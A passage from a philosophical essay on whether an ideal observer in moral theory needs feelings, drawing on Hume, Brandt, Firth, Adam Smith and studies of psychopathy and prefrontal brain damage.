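This refutes claim 2 if the claim is that approval requires an emotion at the moment of approving. But Alston still connects attitudes to feeling. He treats an attitude as a cluster of dispositions, some to act for or against something and others to feel in certain ways. Someone who opposes a war tends to try to hinder it, to be distressed when it escalates, and to be relieved when negotiations begin. Similarly, someone who morally disapproves of an act has some tendency to be shocked or dismayed when people do it. The magistrate can have this tendency and still be too bored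 on some days to feel either emotion.

Many sentimentalists can accept all this, because the entry on sentimentalism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts dispositions to feel as sentiments. An observer with a standing attitude may feel nothing at the moment, just as a glass can be fragile while wrapped in newspaper. An observer that could never feel anything is different, because a being that nothing could ever dismay has no disposition to be dismayed.

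A theorist might try dropping the dispositions to feel and keeping only the dispositions to act. Alston leaves some room for this. He says the two kinds of disposition go together closely, and he follows the emotivist Charles Stevenson in requiring both, but he does not argue that one is impossible without the other. Without dispositions to feel, the observer would still prefer that people not take a day's work from somebody and give him nothing to eat. It would be disposed to prevent this if it could, but would not be upset when it happened.

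Such a preference passes the tests so far. Preferring something is different from believing that it is right, so the definition is not circular. The preference does not aim at truth, as Campbell requires. It is also general, so a disinterested being could have it, and so could a being without emotions. If a bare preference can count as approval, claim 2 is false.

The case against counting it comes from an example that Johnston adapts from the philosopher Warren Quinn. You have a strong urge to turn doorknobs counterclockwise, but you don't want to open any doors, and you don't enjoy the feel of the knobs. The urge might be very effective at making you turn them, but you would have no idea why you were.

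Johnston thinks the knob-turning would still be baffling if the urge were painful and satisfying it brought relief, which is how he imagines a compulsion to wash one's hands. Approving of the urge need not make it intelligible either. Johnston describes a professor with an automatic urge to shout obscenities in department meetings, who decides that he likes the urge because it makes him seem unpredictable and not to be messed with. The shouting may still strike him as absurd while he is doing it. An internet chess addict, by contrast, may wish he didn't want to play, but he understands perfectly well why he does, because he finds chess wonderful. According to Johnston, the knob-turner lacks any sense of the appeal of what he is doing.

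An unfeeling observer's preference against cruelty seems like an urge to turn doorknobs in someone who isn't attracted to them. The preference is steady and impartial, but cruelty does not repel the observer. It would be strange if such a preference made cruelty wrong.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the knob-turner has one isolated urge. The observer could have thousands of coherent preferences, and could explain its preference against unpaid roofing work without lunch by a wider preference against exploiting people. Johnston would presumably answer that such explanations have to end somewhere, and that for us they end in something we find attractive or repellent. That is plausible for human beings, but it is much less clear that it holds for every possible mind, as claim 2 requires. So claim 2 is unproved in its strict form. But Johnston's example still gives a good reason not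 to want an observer whose approval is only a bare preference, whether or not we call it approval.

### Whether feeling is needed to notice things

Johnston also thinks that people without the right feelings miss things: "Absence of appropriate affect makes us aspect-blind." By affect he means being drawn to something or repelled by it, not emotions such as jealousy or pride, which he thinks typically come afterwards. He allows that a cool appraisal is the fitting response to some things.

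Johnston noticed one example while he was chairing his department and reading a great deal of praise. Praise made up of the things admirers generally write is unconvincing, because it shows no sign that the writer has noticed anything specific about the person. A writer who is really taken with somebody picks up details, sometimes including what look like small flaws. He also gives an example from hunting. Many experienced target shooters wince and miss when they first aim at an animal. Johnston thinks part of becoming a hunter is learning not to attend to what made them wince.

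In ideal observer theory, the neighbour's behaviour is not wrong until the observer reacts to it, so before then an unfeeling observer has no wrongness to overlook. In Johnston's own theory, by contrast, things really are appealing or repellent and our feelings detect this, so an unfeeling observer would overlook what is wrong with the behaviour.

At most, the observer might fail to understand something about people. For example, it might know that the couple ate lunch while J. was on the roof but not realise how galling that was. Firth answers that the observer knows everything J. felt and can imagine it vividly.

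That answer is a problem for anyone who reads Firth as excluding all emotion. If imagining J.'s humiliation vividly means feeling something like it, then a trait on Firth's own list gives the observer feelings. If it means only having a very complete description of the humiliation, it is hard to see what vivid imagination adds to omniscience, which Firth listed separately.

A natural reply to Johnston is that people may need feelings to learn what is cruel or generous but not to judge it afterwards. One of Johnston's own cases supports this reply. Halfway through teaching the philosophy of sport for the eighth time, a lecturer begins to hear his own words as if a stranger were saying them. He finds nothing good or bad in what he is doing. Johnston tells the story to show how much the lecturer has lost, but the lecturer can still make judgements. He believes that the course is valuable for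 his students, and he finishes the lecture because he judges it his duty.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an exchange that bears on the same point. Preston Werner imagines two people who see some hoodlums setting fire to a cat. Norma reacts as most of us would, while Pathos lacks the capacity for emotional empathy. They experience the scene differently, and Werner thinks the best explanation is that Norma literally sees the wrongness. Pekka Väyrynen thinks it is simpler to suppose that Norma makes a very fast inference from what she sees, using moral beliefs and habits she already has. If Väyrynen is right, someone like Pathos who had the same beliefs could perhaps reach the same verdict, though more slowly.

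The reply is convincing as a claim about human judges. Westermarck can accept it too, since he requires only that somebody felt a moral emotion before anyone made moral judgements. So a person judging today can rely on feelings that other people had long ago.

An ideal observer without feelings cannot base its verdicts on what human beings have found cruel or generous, because human feelings would then determine what was right and the observer would only record it. A theorist could instead imagine an observer that once had feelings and lost them. But its verdicts would then depend on its earlier feelings, and the theorist would have to explain why those were the right ones. Such an observer might also struggle with new cases. A man who lost his sight at forty still knows that ripe tomatoes are red, but somebody would have to tell him the colour of a fruit he had never seen.

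### Psychopathy and brain damage

Psychologists have studied moral judgement in people whose emotions are weak or abnormal. Psychopathy is a disorder that involves shallow emotions, little empathy or guilt, and often a long record of antisocial behaviour. If moral judgement depends on emotion, psychopaths ought to be bad at it.

Blair (1995), in *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality*, tested this with ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. His task, taken from research on children, compares moral transgressions, such as hitting someone, with conventional ones, such as talking in class. Most people, including young children, think talking in class would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but hitting would still be wrong. Blair predicted that psychopaths would treat both as conventional.

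The comparison group drew the usual distinction between moral and conventional transgressions, but the psychopaths did not. They treated the conventional transgressions like moral ones, as wrong even if someone in authority permitted them, which was the opposite of the error Blair had predicted. They were also much less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair suggested that they may have been trying to show how well they had learned the rules, since they were in custody and had an interest in seeming reformed.

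That explanation makes the result hard to interpret, because a psychopath who could draw the distinction might have given the same answers. The group was also very small, with only ten people.

Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, changed the task so that condemning everything would not help. They gave 109 prisoners with varying levels of psychopathy a list of acts and told them that half were moral violations. The prisoners had to sort the acts by whether each would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade it. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Some components of psychopathy were related to performance, as was intelligence, but the researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

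Later work supports the same conclusion. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2018) combined the results of 23 studies and found only a small association between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement.

This gives only limited support to the idea of an unfeeling observer. Psychopaths have weak or unusual emotions, but they do have some, and many get angry easily. The sorting task also doesn't measure approval. A prisoner can do well by knowing which acts other people think are wrong, much as an atheist can do well in an exam on what the Catholic Church forbids. He then has beliefs about right and wrong, but the observer's reaction cannot be a belief of that kind.

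Brain damage provides a different kind of evidence. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is a region behind the forehead, low and near the middle. Adults who injure it often keep their intelligence and knowledge of social rules but feel much less guilt, embarrassment and compassion than before.

*Damage to the Prefrontal Cortex Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgements* (Koenigs, Young, Adolphs and colleagues, 2007) compared six patients who had damage to the prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain with twelve patients who had brain damage elsewhere and twelve people with no brain damage. Everyone considered fifty short scenarios, some with no moral content and some about serious harm. In the hardest ones, a person could save several lives only by personally doing something awful, such as smothering a crying baby so that soldiers would not find a group of people in hiding. The patients with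 prefrontal damage were more likely than either comparison group to endorse the awful act.

Their answers to the other scenarios were about normal. Like everyone else, they rejected harming someone for a selfish or trivial reason. Ciaramelli, Muccioli, Làdavas and di Pellegrino (2007) found that seven patients with damage to the same region were similarly willing to accept personal harm.

Losing much of one's social emotion in adulthood seems to change some moral judgements and leave many others unchanged. That is roughly what we would expect if people can go on using what they learned when their feelings were intact. In the scenario with the baby, a lesson about not killing conflicts with a lesson about saving lives, and the patients seem to give less weight to the horror of the killing.

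These patients are not dispassionate either. In *Irrational Economic Decision-Making after Ventromedial Prefrontal Damage* (Koenigs and Tranel, 2007), patients played a game in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. The patients rejected unfair offers more often than other people did, even though it cost them money. Their answers about the baby should therefore not be treated as those of a being without emotions.

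The age at injury also seems to matter. *Arrested Development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp, Koenigs and colleagues, 2014) compared people whose injury to the region occurred while they were growing up with people injured there as adults. Those injured early were unusually willing to endorse breaking moral rules or hurting others for their own benefit, while those injured as adults rejected such acts, as most people do. Early damage confined to this region is rare, so the study included few such patients, and an early injury may disrupt much besides emotion. Still, the finding fits the idea that people need certain feelings to learn to care about more than themselves, and need them less once they have learned.

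This evidence can't show that a being without emotions would be unable to approve of anything, because Firth's observer, unlike the patients and prisoners, never had to learn morality. But it does make it harder for Firth to stipulate that the observer has no emotions and is otherwise a normal human being. If the findings about early injuries are right, a person who grew up without the usual feelings would also differ from normal people in other ways, including which acts they would accept.

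## Calm reactions in Hume, Brandt and Firth

David Hume's calm passions lie somewhere between a bare preference, which seems too little to count as approval, and a strong feeling, which seems too intense for a dispassionate judge. Hume thought that these passions, which we hardly feel, guide much of what we do. An ideal observer that approves and disapproves through such passions can react to what people do and still be dispassionate in roughly the everyday sense.

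### Calm passions can be strong

Hume calls a passion calm or violent according to how much it disturbs the person who has it, and weak or strong according to how much it influences what the person does. He argues in *Of the causes of the violent passions*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that a passion's violence often doesn't match its strength. Once a passion has become a settled principle of action, it usually stops causing noticeable agitation. Mattey explains in *Notes on Hume's Treatise* that such a passion meets no opposition, whereas a violent one stirs up opposition that weakens its effects.

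Suppose a baby starts crying at four in the morning. Her father has what Hume would call a violent desire to go on sleeping, but he gets up anyway. If asked what he felt for her while he looked for the bottle, he would probably say "nothing much", but his love for her got him out of bed. Hume counts kindness to children among the calm passions, along with benevolence, resentment and the love of life.

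The same love would become violent if the baby stopped breathing. According to Haruko Inoue, Hume departs from his predecessor Francis Hutcheson, who had distinguished calm affections from passions, by allowing the same passion to be calm or violent. For Hume, a nearby good causes a violent passion, and the same good far off causes a calm one. Opposition also makes passions more violent, which is why people want what they are forbidden to have. Uncertainty has the same effect, and Hume notes that politicians with news to tell first make their listeners curious and then delay, so that the news has more effect.

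An omniscient observer is never uncertain or in suspense, so on Hume's account its passions should be calmer than ours, even if the theorist doesn't add calmness to the definition. But Firth's observer also imagines everything vividly, which should have the opposite effect. Imagining a distant drowning as clearly as one in front of you in effect brings it near, and nearness makes passions violent.

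### Why calm passions pass for reason

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume rejects the common view that passion and reason fight each other and that we are virtuous only as far as we follow reason. He argues that reason in the strict sense judges what is true or false, and cannot move anybody by itself. In his later *Dissertation on the Passions*, he writes that what people ordinarily call reason is "nothing but a general and a calm passion", one that takes a broad and distant view of things. When we say that reason has won, a calm passion has usually overcome a violent one.

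Adding up a bill involves no inner disturbance, and neither does the father's love at four in the morning, so someone who goes only by how the two feel can easily mistake them for the work of the same faculty. Hume thought we know calm passions more by their effects than by any feeling.

This suggests one reason why a judge without passions can seem attractive. People may think they are picturing somebody who decides by reason alone when they are picturing somebody whose passions are calm. It also makes the puzzle less severe, since a judge with calm passions could still feel approval.

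But we know calm passions mainly by their effects, which is awkward for ideal observer theory. The father shows his love by getting up, whereas the observer never does anything. If it hardly feels its disapproval and never acts on it, we need some other way to distinguish disapproval from indifference. A theorist can say that the observer would prevent the act if it could, but that is also true of a bare preference, and Johnston's doorknob-turner shows why a bare preference is unsatisfying.

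A calm passion is an improvement only if it includes some attraction or repulsion, however faint. Hume's own psychology requires this. In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, he calls pleasure and pain the chief spring of the human mind and says that without them we would be largely incapable of passion or desire. So an observer with Hume's calm passions must still be able to find things pleasant or painful.

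### Correcting for distance

Hume's general point of view is meant to make moral judgement fairer. This is connected to making it calmer but is not the same, since people can be calm about a wrong simply because it happened to somebody else.

J.'s sister would probably be furious about the skylight and someone reading the story on a train only mildly annoyed, yet they can agree about how badly the neighbour behaved. Hume noticed that moral judgement and feeling diverge in this way. We catch other people's feelings through what he called sympathy, and more easily from those who are close to us or like us. But we approve of a just person in the distant past as much as of an equally just person in our own town, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on sentimentalism explains.

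If we each called people good or bad according to our feelings at the time, we would constantly contradict one another, and we would contradict ourselves whenever our circumstances changed. Hume thinks we avoid this by taking a common point of view. We set aside our interests, our mood and our relationship to the person we are judging, and sympathise with the people that person deals with. In the skylight case, the sister and the reader would both consider what the neighbour is like for those around him, including J.

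Hume also corrects for luck. A generous woman who is bedridden may never help anybody, so her generosity gives us no actual benefit to others to be pleased by. We still think her as good as a generous woman who is well, because we consider the effects her character tends to have.

Hume compares this to eyesight. Distant objects keep looking small even though we do not say that they have shrunk, and feelings can persist in the same way. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, stresses that Hume carefully distinguishes what we feel from what we say. The reader on the train can condemn the neighbour as firmly as the sister does, without becoming furious.

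Firth's observer can't correct its verdicts in that way. If it felt only mildly annoyed but judged the act to be seriously wrong, something other than its reaction would determine how wrong the act was. So its reactions have to be correct from the start.

Sayre-McCord argues that Hume's standpoint is not an ideal observer's, although many readers, including Firth, have taken it to be one. An ideal observer responds to the actual effects of a person's character on everybody. Someone who takes Hume's point of view usually considers only a narrow circle of people and the effects that such a character tends to have on them. Ordinary people can take this point of view, but they cannot know everything, as an ideal observer would. Sayre-McCord also thinks that people who disagree about the effects of somebody's character will disagree in much the same way about what an omniscient observer would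 feel. He grants that it is open to debate whether Hume's standard is the best available.

In *Hume’s General Point of View*, Ben-Moshe looks for a middle way. On his reconstruction, spectators who have sympathised with different people in the person's circles construct the general point of view together. He thinks this supports a modest ideal observer theory.

### Calm feelings or faint love

Hume's readers disagree about what kind of feeling he takes moral approval to be. In one passage of the *Treatise* he puts the sense of beauty and deformity in actions among the calm impressions, and love and hatred among the violent ones. This suggests that approving of somebody is different from loving them. But elsewhere he describes approval and blame as "a fainter and more imperceptible love or hatred".

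Swain (1992), in *Passionate Objectivity*, takes that description literally, as Páll Árdal had done before her. Her argument depends on Hume's account of pride and love. If I am proud of my garden, its beauty causes the pride, but the pride is directed at me. Love is similar, except that it is directed at somebody else. Swain argues that approval has the same structure, so that when a person's honesty pleases us, the pleasure gives rise to a kind of love for the person.

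This love is moral because we consider the honesty without reference to our own interests. Swain gives the example of a brave and honest rival, whom we may admire and resent for the same qualities. If the rival became our business partner, we would probably stop resenting them, but we would still admire them. Moral sentiments are therefore calm in that they are both less intense and steadier than feelings that involve our interests.

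Louis Loeb denies that moral sentiments are passions in Hume's sense. Cohon (2019), in *Moral Sentiments in Hume and Adam Smith*, takes no side on that question. She leans against Árdal's view that moral sentiments are forms of love and hatred, but leaves the matter open because some passages support it and others count strongly against it. She thinks it matters more that approval, like love and pride, is an assessment of a person and not an urge to get something. For example, she admires the sprinter Florence Griffith Joyner but has no wish to be like her and doesn't like running.

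The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Hume says his division between calm and violent impressions is far from exact. Poetry can send people into raptures, and love can fade until they barely notice it. So approval could be both calm and a form of love.

Firth's observer could have it on either view. Love for an honest woman is general in the sense that matters to Firth if it depends on her honesty and the observer would feel it equally for anybody as honest. It may sound like a particular emotion because it is directed at her.

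### Brandt's calm frame of mind

Richard Brandt made calmness part of the definition of a moral term. His 1959 book *Ethical Theory* defines "x is better than y" to mean that anyone would prefer x to y if they were fully informed about both, vividly imaginative, impartial, "in a calm frame of mind" and otherwise normal. Because the reaction is a preference, Brandt does not have to identify a special feeling of approval. In Cohon's example, she can admire a sprinter without preferring anything in particular, which suggests that Brandt's account may leave something out.

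The formula may require only that the judge be calm when starting to consider the case. A woman who has just been shouting at her landlord on the phone, for example, would do better to wait until the evening before deciding how her father should divide his estate. On a stricter reading, the judge must also stay calm while considering the case, whatever it involves.

The looser reading fits better with what Brandt wrote four years later in *Moral Philosophy and The Analysis of Language* (1963). There he asks which preferences are rational, meaning those a person would have with perfect knowledge and in a "normal frame of mind". He suggests that certain attitudes may be inevitable in well-informed people who grew up among others in the normal way and are free from the distortions that fear and anxiety produce. He is concerned with distortion, and horror at something horrifying need not cause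 any.

In his lecture, Brandt also corrects for distance differently from Hume. Some people choose a smaller good today over a larger one next week. Brandt thinks that nobody with perfect knowledge would do so merely because of the date, leaving aside such things as the chance of dying in the meantime. He suspects that people make this choice because they find the later experience harder to imagine, or forget that they are the ones who will have it. His remedy is to imagine the later experience just as vividly. Hume's calm and distant view would reduce the bias towards what is near by making near things affect us less, whereas Brandt's vivid imagination would do so by making distant things affect us more. The two methods would therefore leave a judge in very different states of mind.

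### What Firth did and did not require

Brandt's formula appeals to calm responses. It otherwise resembles Firth's list, but none of Firth's six traits requires calmness. Although "dispassionate" ordinarily suggests calm, Firth's definition excludes only particular emotions, whether calm or violent. His observer therefore cannot feel the sleepy father's calm love, because it is love for the father's own daughter in particular, but can feel violent rage at anyone who beats a dog.

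Readers who think Firth relied on calm responses may be taking the idea from Hume, whom Firth himself read as an ideal observer theorist. Campbell points out that philosophers, including R. M. Hare, have also associated Firth's observer with benevolence, even though Firth left it off his list. Firth's list and definitions don't rely on calm responses, so a claim that he did would need support from another passage.

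Firth might have done well to require calmness too, though. A judge who has slept badly may be harsher with everybody that day. His irritation favours nobody, so it is not a particular emotion, and if he were always this irritable he would also be consistent. Brandt's formula disqualifies him, at least if his irritability counts as a lack of calm. Firth could rule him out only by saying that a normal human being is not so irritable.

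### What calmness leaves open

Calmness limits how much disturbance a reaction involves, but there must first be a reaction. A heavily sedated man is calm and may have no view about anything. Brandt's judge, like Firth's observer, presumably cares about one outcome more than another because he is "otherwise normal". Brandt made this more explicit in 1963, when he asked what moral rules a rational person with a normal degree of altruism would want. He added altruism as a separate condition, alongside knowledge and a normal frame of mind.

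Calmness also does not determine whether a reaction is favourable or hostile. Hume lists resentment as well as benevolence among the calm passions. A landlord who has spent twenty years getting rid of tenants of a certain religion might no longer feel much when he does it. His hostility would have become a settled principle of action, which is how Hume thinks a strong passion becomes calm. Taking Hume's general point of view might correct the landlord, but only because it would make him sympathise with the tenants.

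A massacre is a harder test. If soldiers shoot three hundred villagers in one afternoon, a calm response can seem inadequate, as if the judge had failed to grasp what happened.

The theorist has a good reply in Hume's distinction between calm and weak passions. We can measure how seriously the observer takes the massacre by what it would accept to prevent it. It might prefer ten thousand burglaries to the massacre without being agitated at all. A forensic pathologist who spends four months identifying bodies from a mass grave has to be calm for most of that time, and nobody would accuse her of taking the deaths lightly. Calmness may even help the observer compare harms, since people who are horrified by thirty deaths are rarely ten times as horrified by three hundred.

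Still, if the pathologist had never been shaken by the work, her colleagues might wonder whether she fully understood it. *Judicial Emotion as Vice or Virtue, Perspectives both Ancient and New* gives this suspicion some support by describing the psychological view that emotions involve appraisals. On this view, sadness indicates a belief that one has suffered an irrevocable loss, so someone who feels no sadness may not have taken in the loss.

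The ideal observer has taken in the massacre, because it knows about every death and can imagine each one. It also cannot miss how grave the massacre is, because the gravity depends on its reaction. So the worry must be that a calm observer would make the massacre less grave than we think it is. This does not follow if gravity depends on how strong the reaction is, not on how violent it is.

A more serious problem is that a normal human being seems very unlikely to stay calm while vividly imagining three hundred people being shot. Most people who read calmly about a massacre can do so because it happened far away or long ago, and they do not picture it in much detail. Their calm comes partly from distance, which a fair judge is supposed to correct for. On the strict reading, then, Brandt's formula seems to require a judge who is vividly imaginative, calm and otherwise normal in a case where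 no one could be all three.

The looser reading avoids this problem. The judge comes to the case without panic or a bad temper, imagines the shootings, and is appalled. This account of good judgement is sensible, but it no longer solves the puzzle by appealing to calm reactions, since the reaction is now violent. The horror is acceptable in an impartial judge because the judge would feel it whoever the villagers were. So in the hardest cases the theorist has to rely on Firth's distinction between general and particular emotions.

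Real courts may have better reasons to want calm. An angry judge may misread the evidence or stop listening to the defence, but anger cannot mislead the ideal observer about the facts, because it already knows them all. *Judicial Emotion* is part of a wider debate about whether judges should have emotions on the bench. Some people cite Aristotle in favour of judges who are rightly angry, but *Dispassionate Judges Encountering Hot-headed Aristotelians* argues that he does not support this view and in some places seems worried about judges who decide in an emotional state.

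### Rankin's passionate judge

Rankin thinks it is a mistake to want a dispassionate judge at all, partly because passion provides a motive to act. Rankin also argues that a passionate judge brings ethical decisions within human grasp.

The point about what humans can grasp has some force. Linda Zagzebski, whom Kawall quotes, observes that anyone can try to be impartial, but that it is much harder to imagine how one would respond if one were omniscient. But the difficulty she describes comes from the observer's knowledge, and giving the observer passions would not remove it.

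Kawall replied to such worries four years before Rankin's paper, arguing that we only need to predict how the observer would react. We can learn to predict a bat's reactions without being able to echolocate. Similarly, we can be confident that an ideal observer would react negatively to torture, and the suffering involved explains why. We may get complicated cases wrong, but that is true of every plausible moral theory.

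The comparison with bats also helps Rankin a little. We can watch bats but not ideal observers, so we have to predict an ideal observer's reactions starting from our own. Our reactions are a better guide to a being with feelings like ours than to one with no feelings. This supports giving the observer human emotions, but it doesn't support making them violent, since calm passions are as human as any others.

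Rankin's other argument, about motivation, depends on whom the passion is supposed to motivate. The observer never acts, so it needs no motive. And its passions would not automatically become ours, since one person's fury often doesn't move another. Rankin would have to show that people care more about a passionate judge's verdicts than a calm one's.

A defender of the theory can also deny that a standard of rightness needs to motivate anybody. The right dose of a medicine is right even if the patient can't bring himself to swallow it. Brandt makes a similar point about rational choice with the example of an alcoholic who believes that another drink would be irrational and has one anyway. Brandt says this man needs medical advice, sympathy or exhortation, because he already knows what is reasonable and his problem is motivation. Hume likewise thinks calm passions can be strong enough to govern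 a life, but advises anyone who wants to push a man into action to work on his violent ones.

Hume argued that morality cannot come from reason alone, partly because morality moves people to act and reason by itself does not. It would be strange to call the ideal observer's reactions a moral standard if nobody who understood what the observer would disapprove of ever cared about it.

The theorist can accept this without making the observer passionate in Rankin's sense. If the observer's reactions come from normal human concerns, most people already share those concerns to some extent, and learning that the observer would disapprove of something will often make them somewhat reluctant to do it. The polite landlord may not feel reluctant, but he would be no more likely to if the observer were furious with him.

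## Whether the observer needs sympathy or benevolence

Firth's observer cares about other people only because it is otherwise a normal human being, and normal human beings vary a lot in how much they care. A theorist who wants this concern to be more dependable can write it into the observer's definition. Adam Smith's impartial spectator has sympathy, and Campbell's ideal observer has benevolence. Sympathy and benevolence work differently and lead to different verdicts.

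### How Smith's spectator comes to approve

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith uses "sympathy" to mean fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy, gratitude and rage. He does not use it to mean kindness or pity.

An insult can show how this produces approval. At a parish meeting, the treasurer falsely accuses Alan of stealing from the roof fund, and Alan is furious. A woman who came only to discuss parking hears the accusation. She knows neither man.

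First she imagines being in Alan's place. Smith thinks we have no other way of finding out what people feel. Even if our own brother were on the rack, we could not sense his pain, so we would have to imagine what we would feel in his place.

Imagining this makes her angry too. Her anger is weaker than Alan's, because she never quite forgets that nobody has accused her of anything.

She then compares her anger with Alan's. He has stood up, gone red, accused the treasurer of lying and demanded an apology. She finds she can go along with this. According to Smith, that is enough for her to approve of Alan's anger, because approving of a passion is noticing that one entirely sympathises with it.

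Smith thinks that onlookers always feel less than the person concerned, but that the gap can narrow. People badly want sympathy and know that onlookers feel less, so they lower their passions to a level that others can share. The feelings never become identical, but they come close enough for people to get along.

Anger has to be restrained more than most passions before an observer can sympathize with it. In the chapter *Of the Unsocial Passions*, Smith explains that a quarrel divides our sympathy. The woman also imagines being the treasurer, with a large builder shouting at him, and her fear for the treasurer dampens her anger on Alan's behalf. If Alan throws a chair, she can no longer sympathize with his anger. Smith adds elsewhere in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* that such excessive anger makes us resent the angry man and side with his target. But if Alan is too meek and just looks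 at his shoes, she will think him spineless. If he answers mildly, and clearly not out of fear, she will probably be angrier with the treasurer than if Alan had shouted.

This judge is impartial but still feels anger. She has no connection with either man and would react the same way if Alan had falsely accused the treasurer. Her anger is therefore general in Firth's sense, and his ideal observer could share it. She also doesn't need a principle about how much anger a false accusation permits, and such a principle would have made her own reaction unnecessary.

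She also doesn't have to be angry at the time. Smith describes passing a stranger in the street who looks deeply distressed, and hearing that the man's father has just died. We approve of his grief even if we are busy and feel almost nothing, because we know from experience that we would share it if we took the time to picture his situation.

Sympathy in Smith's sense depends more on the situation than on what the other person feels. We pity someone who has lost his reason even if he is laughing and singing. So the spectator could be indignant about the skylight on J.'s behalf even if J. himself were too easy-going to mind. We can also know exactly what somebody feels and have no sympathy, as in Harman's example of a man who is terribly upset about a scratched knee (*Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, 1986).

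With a better imagination, the woman might imagine being Alan himself, with his temper and his thirty years of slights from this treasurer. She would then feel exactly what he feels, and would approve even if he threw the chair. Ben-Moshe points out that early in the book Smith describes imagining how we ourselves would feel in another person's situation, and near the end he describes imagining how that person feels in it. The second exercise helps us understand what matters to people, but approval cannot rest on it alone, because we would then approve of everyone's passions. If Firth's observer judged by Smith's method, it would have this problem in an extreme form, since it can imagine every life perfectly.

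Harman's partial answer is that a more knowledgeable spectator would not underestimate how much a stubbed toe hurts, but would still favour some restraint. It would have learned this restraint by living among people who underestimate others' pain and whose sympathy it wanted. That is plausible for a spectator who grew up among other people, but Firth's observer did not. The answer also makes the spectator's verdicts depend on local convention, and Harman accepts that Smith's theory relies more on convention than Hume's does.

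### An impartial spectator made from partial ones

Ben-Moshe thinks this human background is an advantage. He defends Smith's spectator as a modest ideal observer whose standpoint people can construct from their own experience.

People judge one another, and we learn to see ourselves as others see us. But their judgments are often unreliable. Some of Alan's neighbours haven't heard his side, and one owes the treasurer money. Once Alan notices this, he can imagine an onlooker who knows the facts and has nothing to gain. Smith calls this onlooker the impartial spectator, and also conscience. The spectator must know the relevant facts but need not be omniscient.

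A spectator imagined by a slaveholder might see nothing wrong with slavery, so Ben-Moshe distinguishes two stages. A societal impartial spectator applies local standards fairly and with knowledge of the facts. A universal one considers everyone an action affects, including people the local standards ignore. People move from the first stage to the second by learning more about those who were ignored and sympathising with them.

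Ben-Moshe's example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. Newton wrote in 1788 that he had often slept in African towns, alone in a house full of goods with only a mat for a door, and felt safer than anybody could in London without strong locks. He used such experiences to answer people who called Africans savages. To make readers sympathise, he told them about a crewman who threw a slave's baby overboard because its crying kept him awake, and he was sure any tender mother would feel for the Africans. Ben-Moshe grants that Newton's conversion to Christianity may explain part of his change of mind, and that the case does not show he reached the universal standpoint.

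The universal spectator rules out slavery and genocide but does not replace every local standard. Smith thought that manners people admired in Russia would seem barbarous at the French court, and Ben-Moshe sees no need to overrule either standard.

Ben-Moshe also asks whether this spectator could be cruel, and whether Smith needs to add benevolence. He thinks knowledge, impartiality and sympathy are enough. He also mentions Smith's observation that people enjoy being able to sympathise with others and are hurt when they cannot.

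This doesn't quite rule out cruelty. Smith says I judge your resentment by my resentment and your love by my love, because I have nothing else to judge them by. A spectator who enjoyed humiliating people would enjoy it in the treasurer's place, and so would tend to approve. But the spectator must also take Alan's place, and even bullies generally hate being humiliated. Smith also thought even the greatest ruffian has some pity. So his method would give a cruel spectator a reason to object as well as a reason to approve, which is more than Firth's list guarantees. It still relies on the spectator having roughly ordinary human passions, much as Firth relies on the observer being otherwise normal.

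### Wanting to deserve approval

The philosopher Nick Zangwill objects that theories of this kind misdescribe why people do what they think is right. If an act is right because certain people would approve of it, then wanting to do right seems to be wanting their approval. But people sometimes do something simply because it is right.

Ben-Moshe answers with Smith's distinction between wanting praise and wanting to be worthy of it. For example, a boy's mother may praise him for a drawing his brother did. He may enjoy the praise at first, but it soon stops satisfying him because he knows she is wrong about who drew it. Later he realises that she would praise anything he drew, and he wants someone else's opinion. If he continues this way, he will end up wanting the approval of a judge who is fully informed and has no stake. He can satisfy that desire by knowing that such a judge would approve,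 even if nobody around him does.

This is a plausible story about growing up, though Ben-Moshe acknowledges that he has no empirical studies to support it. Harman notices a further difficulty. In Smith's theory, being worthy of approval just means that an impartial spectator would approve, so a person who wants to be worthy of approval still cares about a spectator's opinion, although the spectator is imaginary.

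Harman finds a better answer in Smith's account of conscience. A child first imagines how others see him because he wants their sympathy, and over time this becomes a habit. But the imagined onlooker is the child himself, looking at his own behaviour from a certain perspective, and this changes what he wants. He ends up not wanting to cheat people, even when he is not thinking about anybody's approval.

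Kawall gives the example of a father who runs into a burning house to save his child because he loves the child, without thinking about ideal observers. An ideal observer can approve of what he does, perhaps all the more because he didn't consider whether it would.

### Why the spectator cares and why the agent acts

Harman once wrote in a textbook that impartial spectator theories could not explain moral motivation, but reading Smith changed his mind. He now asks how such theories explain why the spectator cares what people do, why people are moved to act morally, and why the spectator's concerns should fit with people's motives.

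Francis Hutcheson, who wrote before Hume and Smith, used benevolence to explain both moral action and moral approval. He held that people naturally like others to be happy, which makes them help others and makes spectators approve when they do. Neither the person acting nor the spectator needs to think about approval or rightness. The theory also leads directly to utilitarianism, the view that the best act is the one that produces the most happiness overall.

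Harman admires this theory but thinks benevolence is too weak a motive. A man who throws away a charity's letter without opening it may be horrified at the idea of taking ten pounds from its collection tin. General benevolence cannot explain the difference, since the charity ends up with ten pounds less either way.

On Harman's reading, Hume reserves benevolence for the spectator and explains much of the agent's honesty by self-interest, because nobody wants to deal with a cheat. Self-interest is strong enough to motivate honesty, but it seems to be the wrong kind of motive. Immanuel Kant's example was a shopkeeper who gives children the correct change because cheating them would be bad for business. He does the right thing, but not from a moral motive.

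In Smith's theory, the spectator and the agent are alike because both look at the situation impartially, and a person who looks at situations this way often enough comes to care about what the spectator cares about. Harman thinks this is the best of the three theories, but he is undecided between it and a theory that starts with an ideal agent acting on their own principles.

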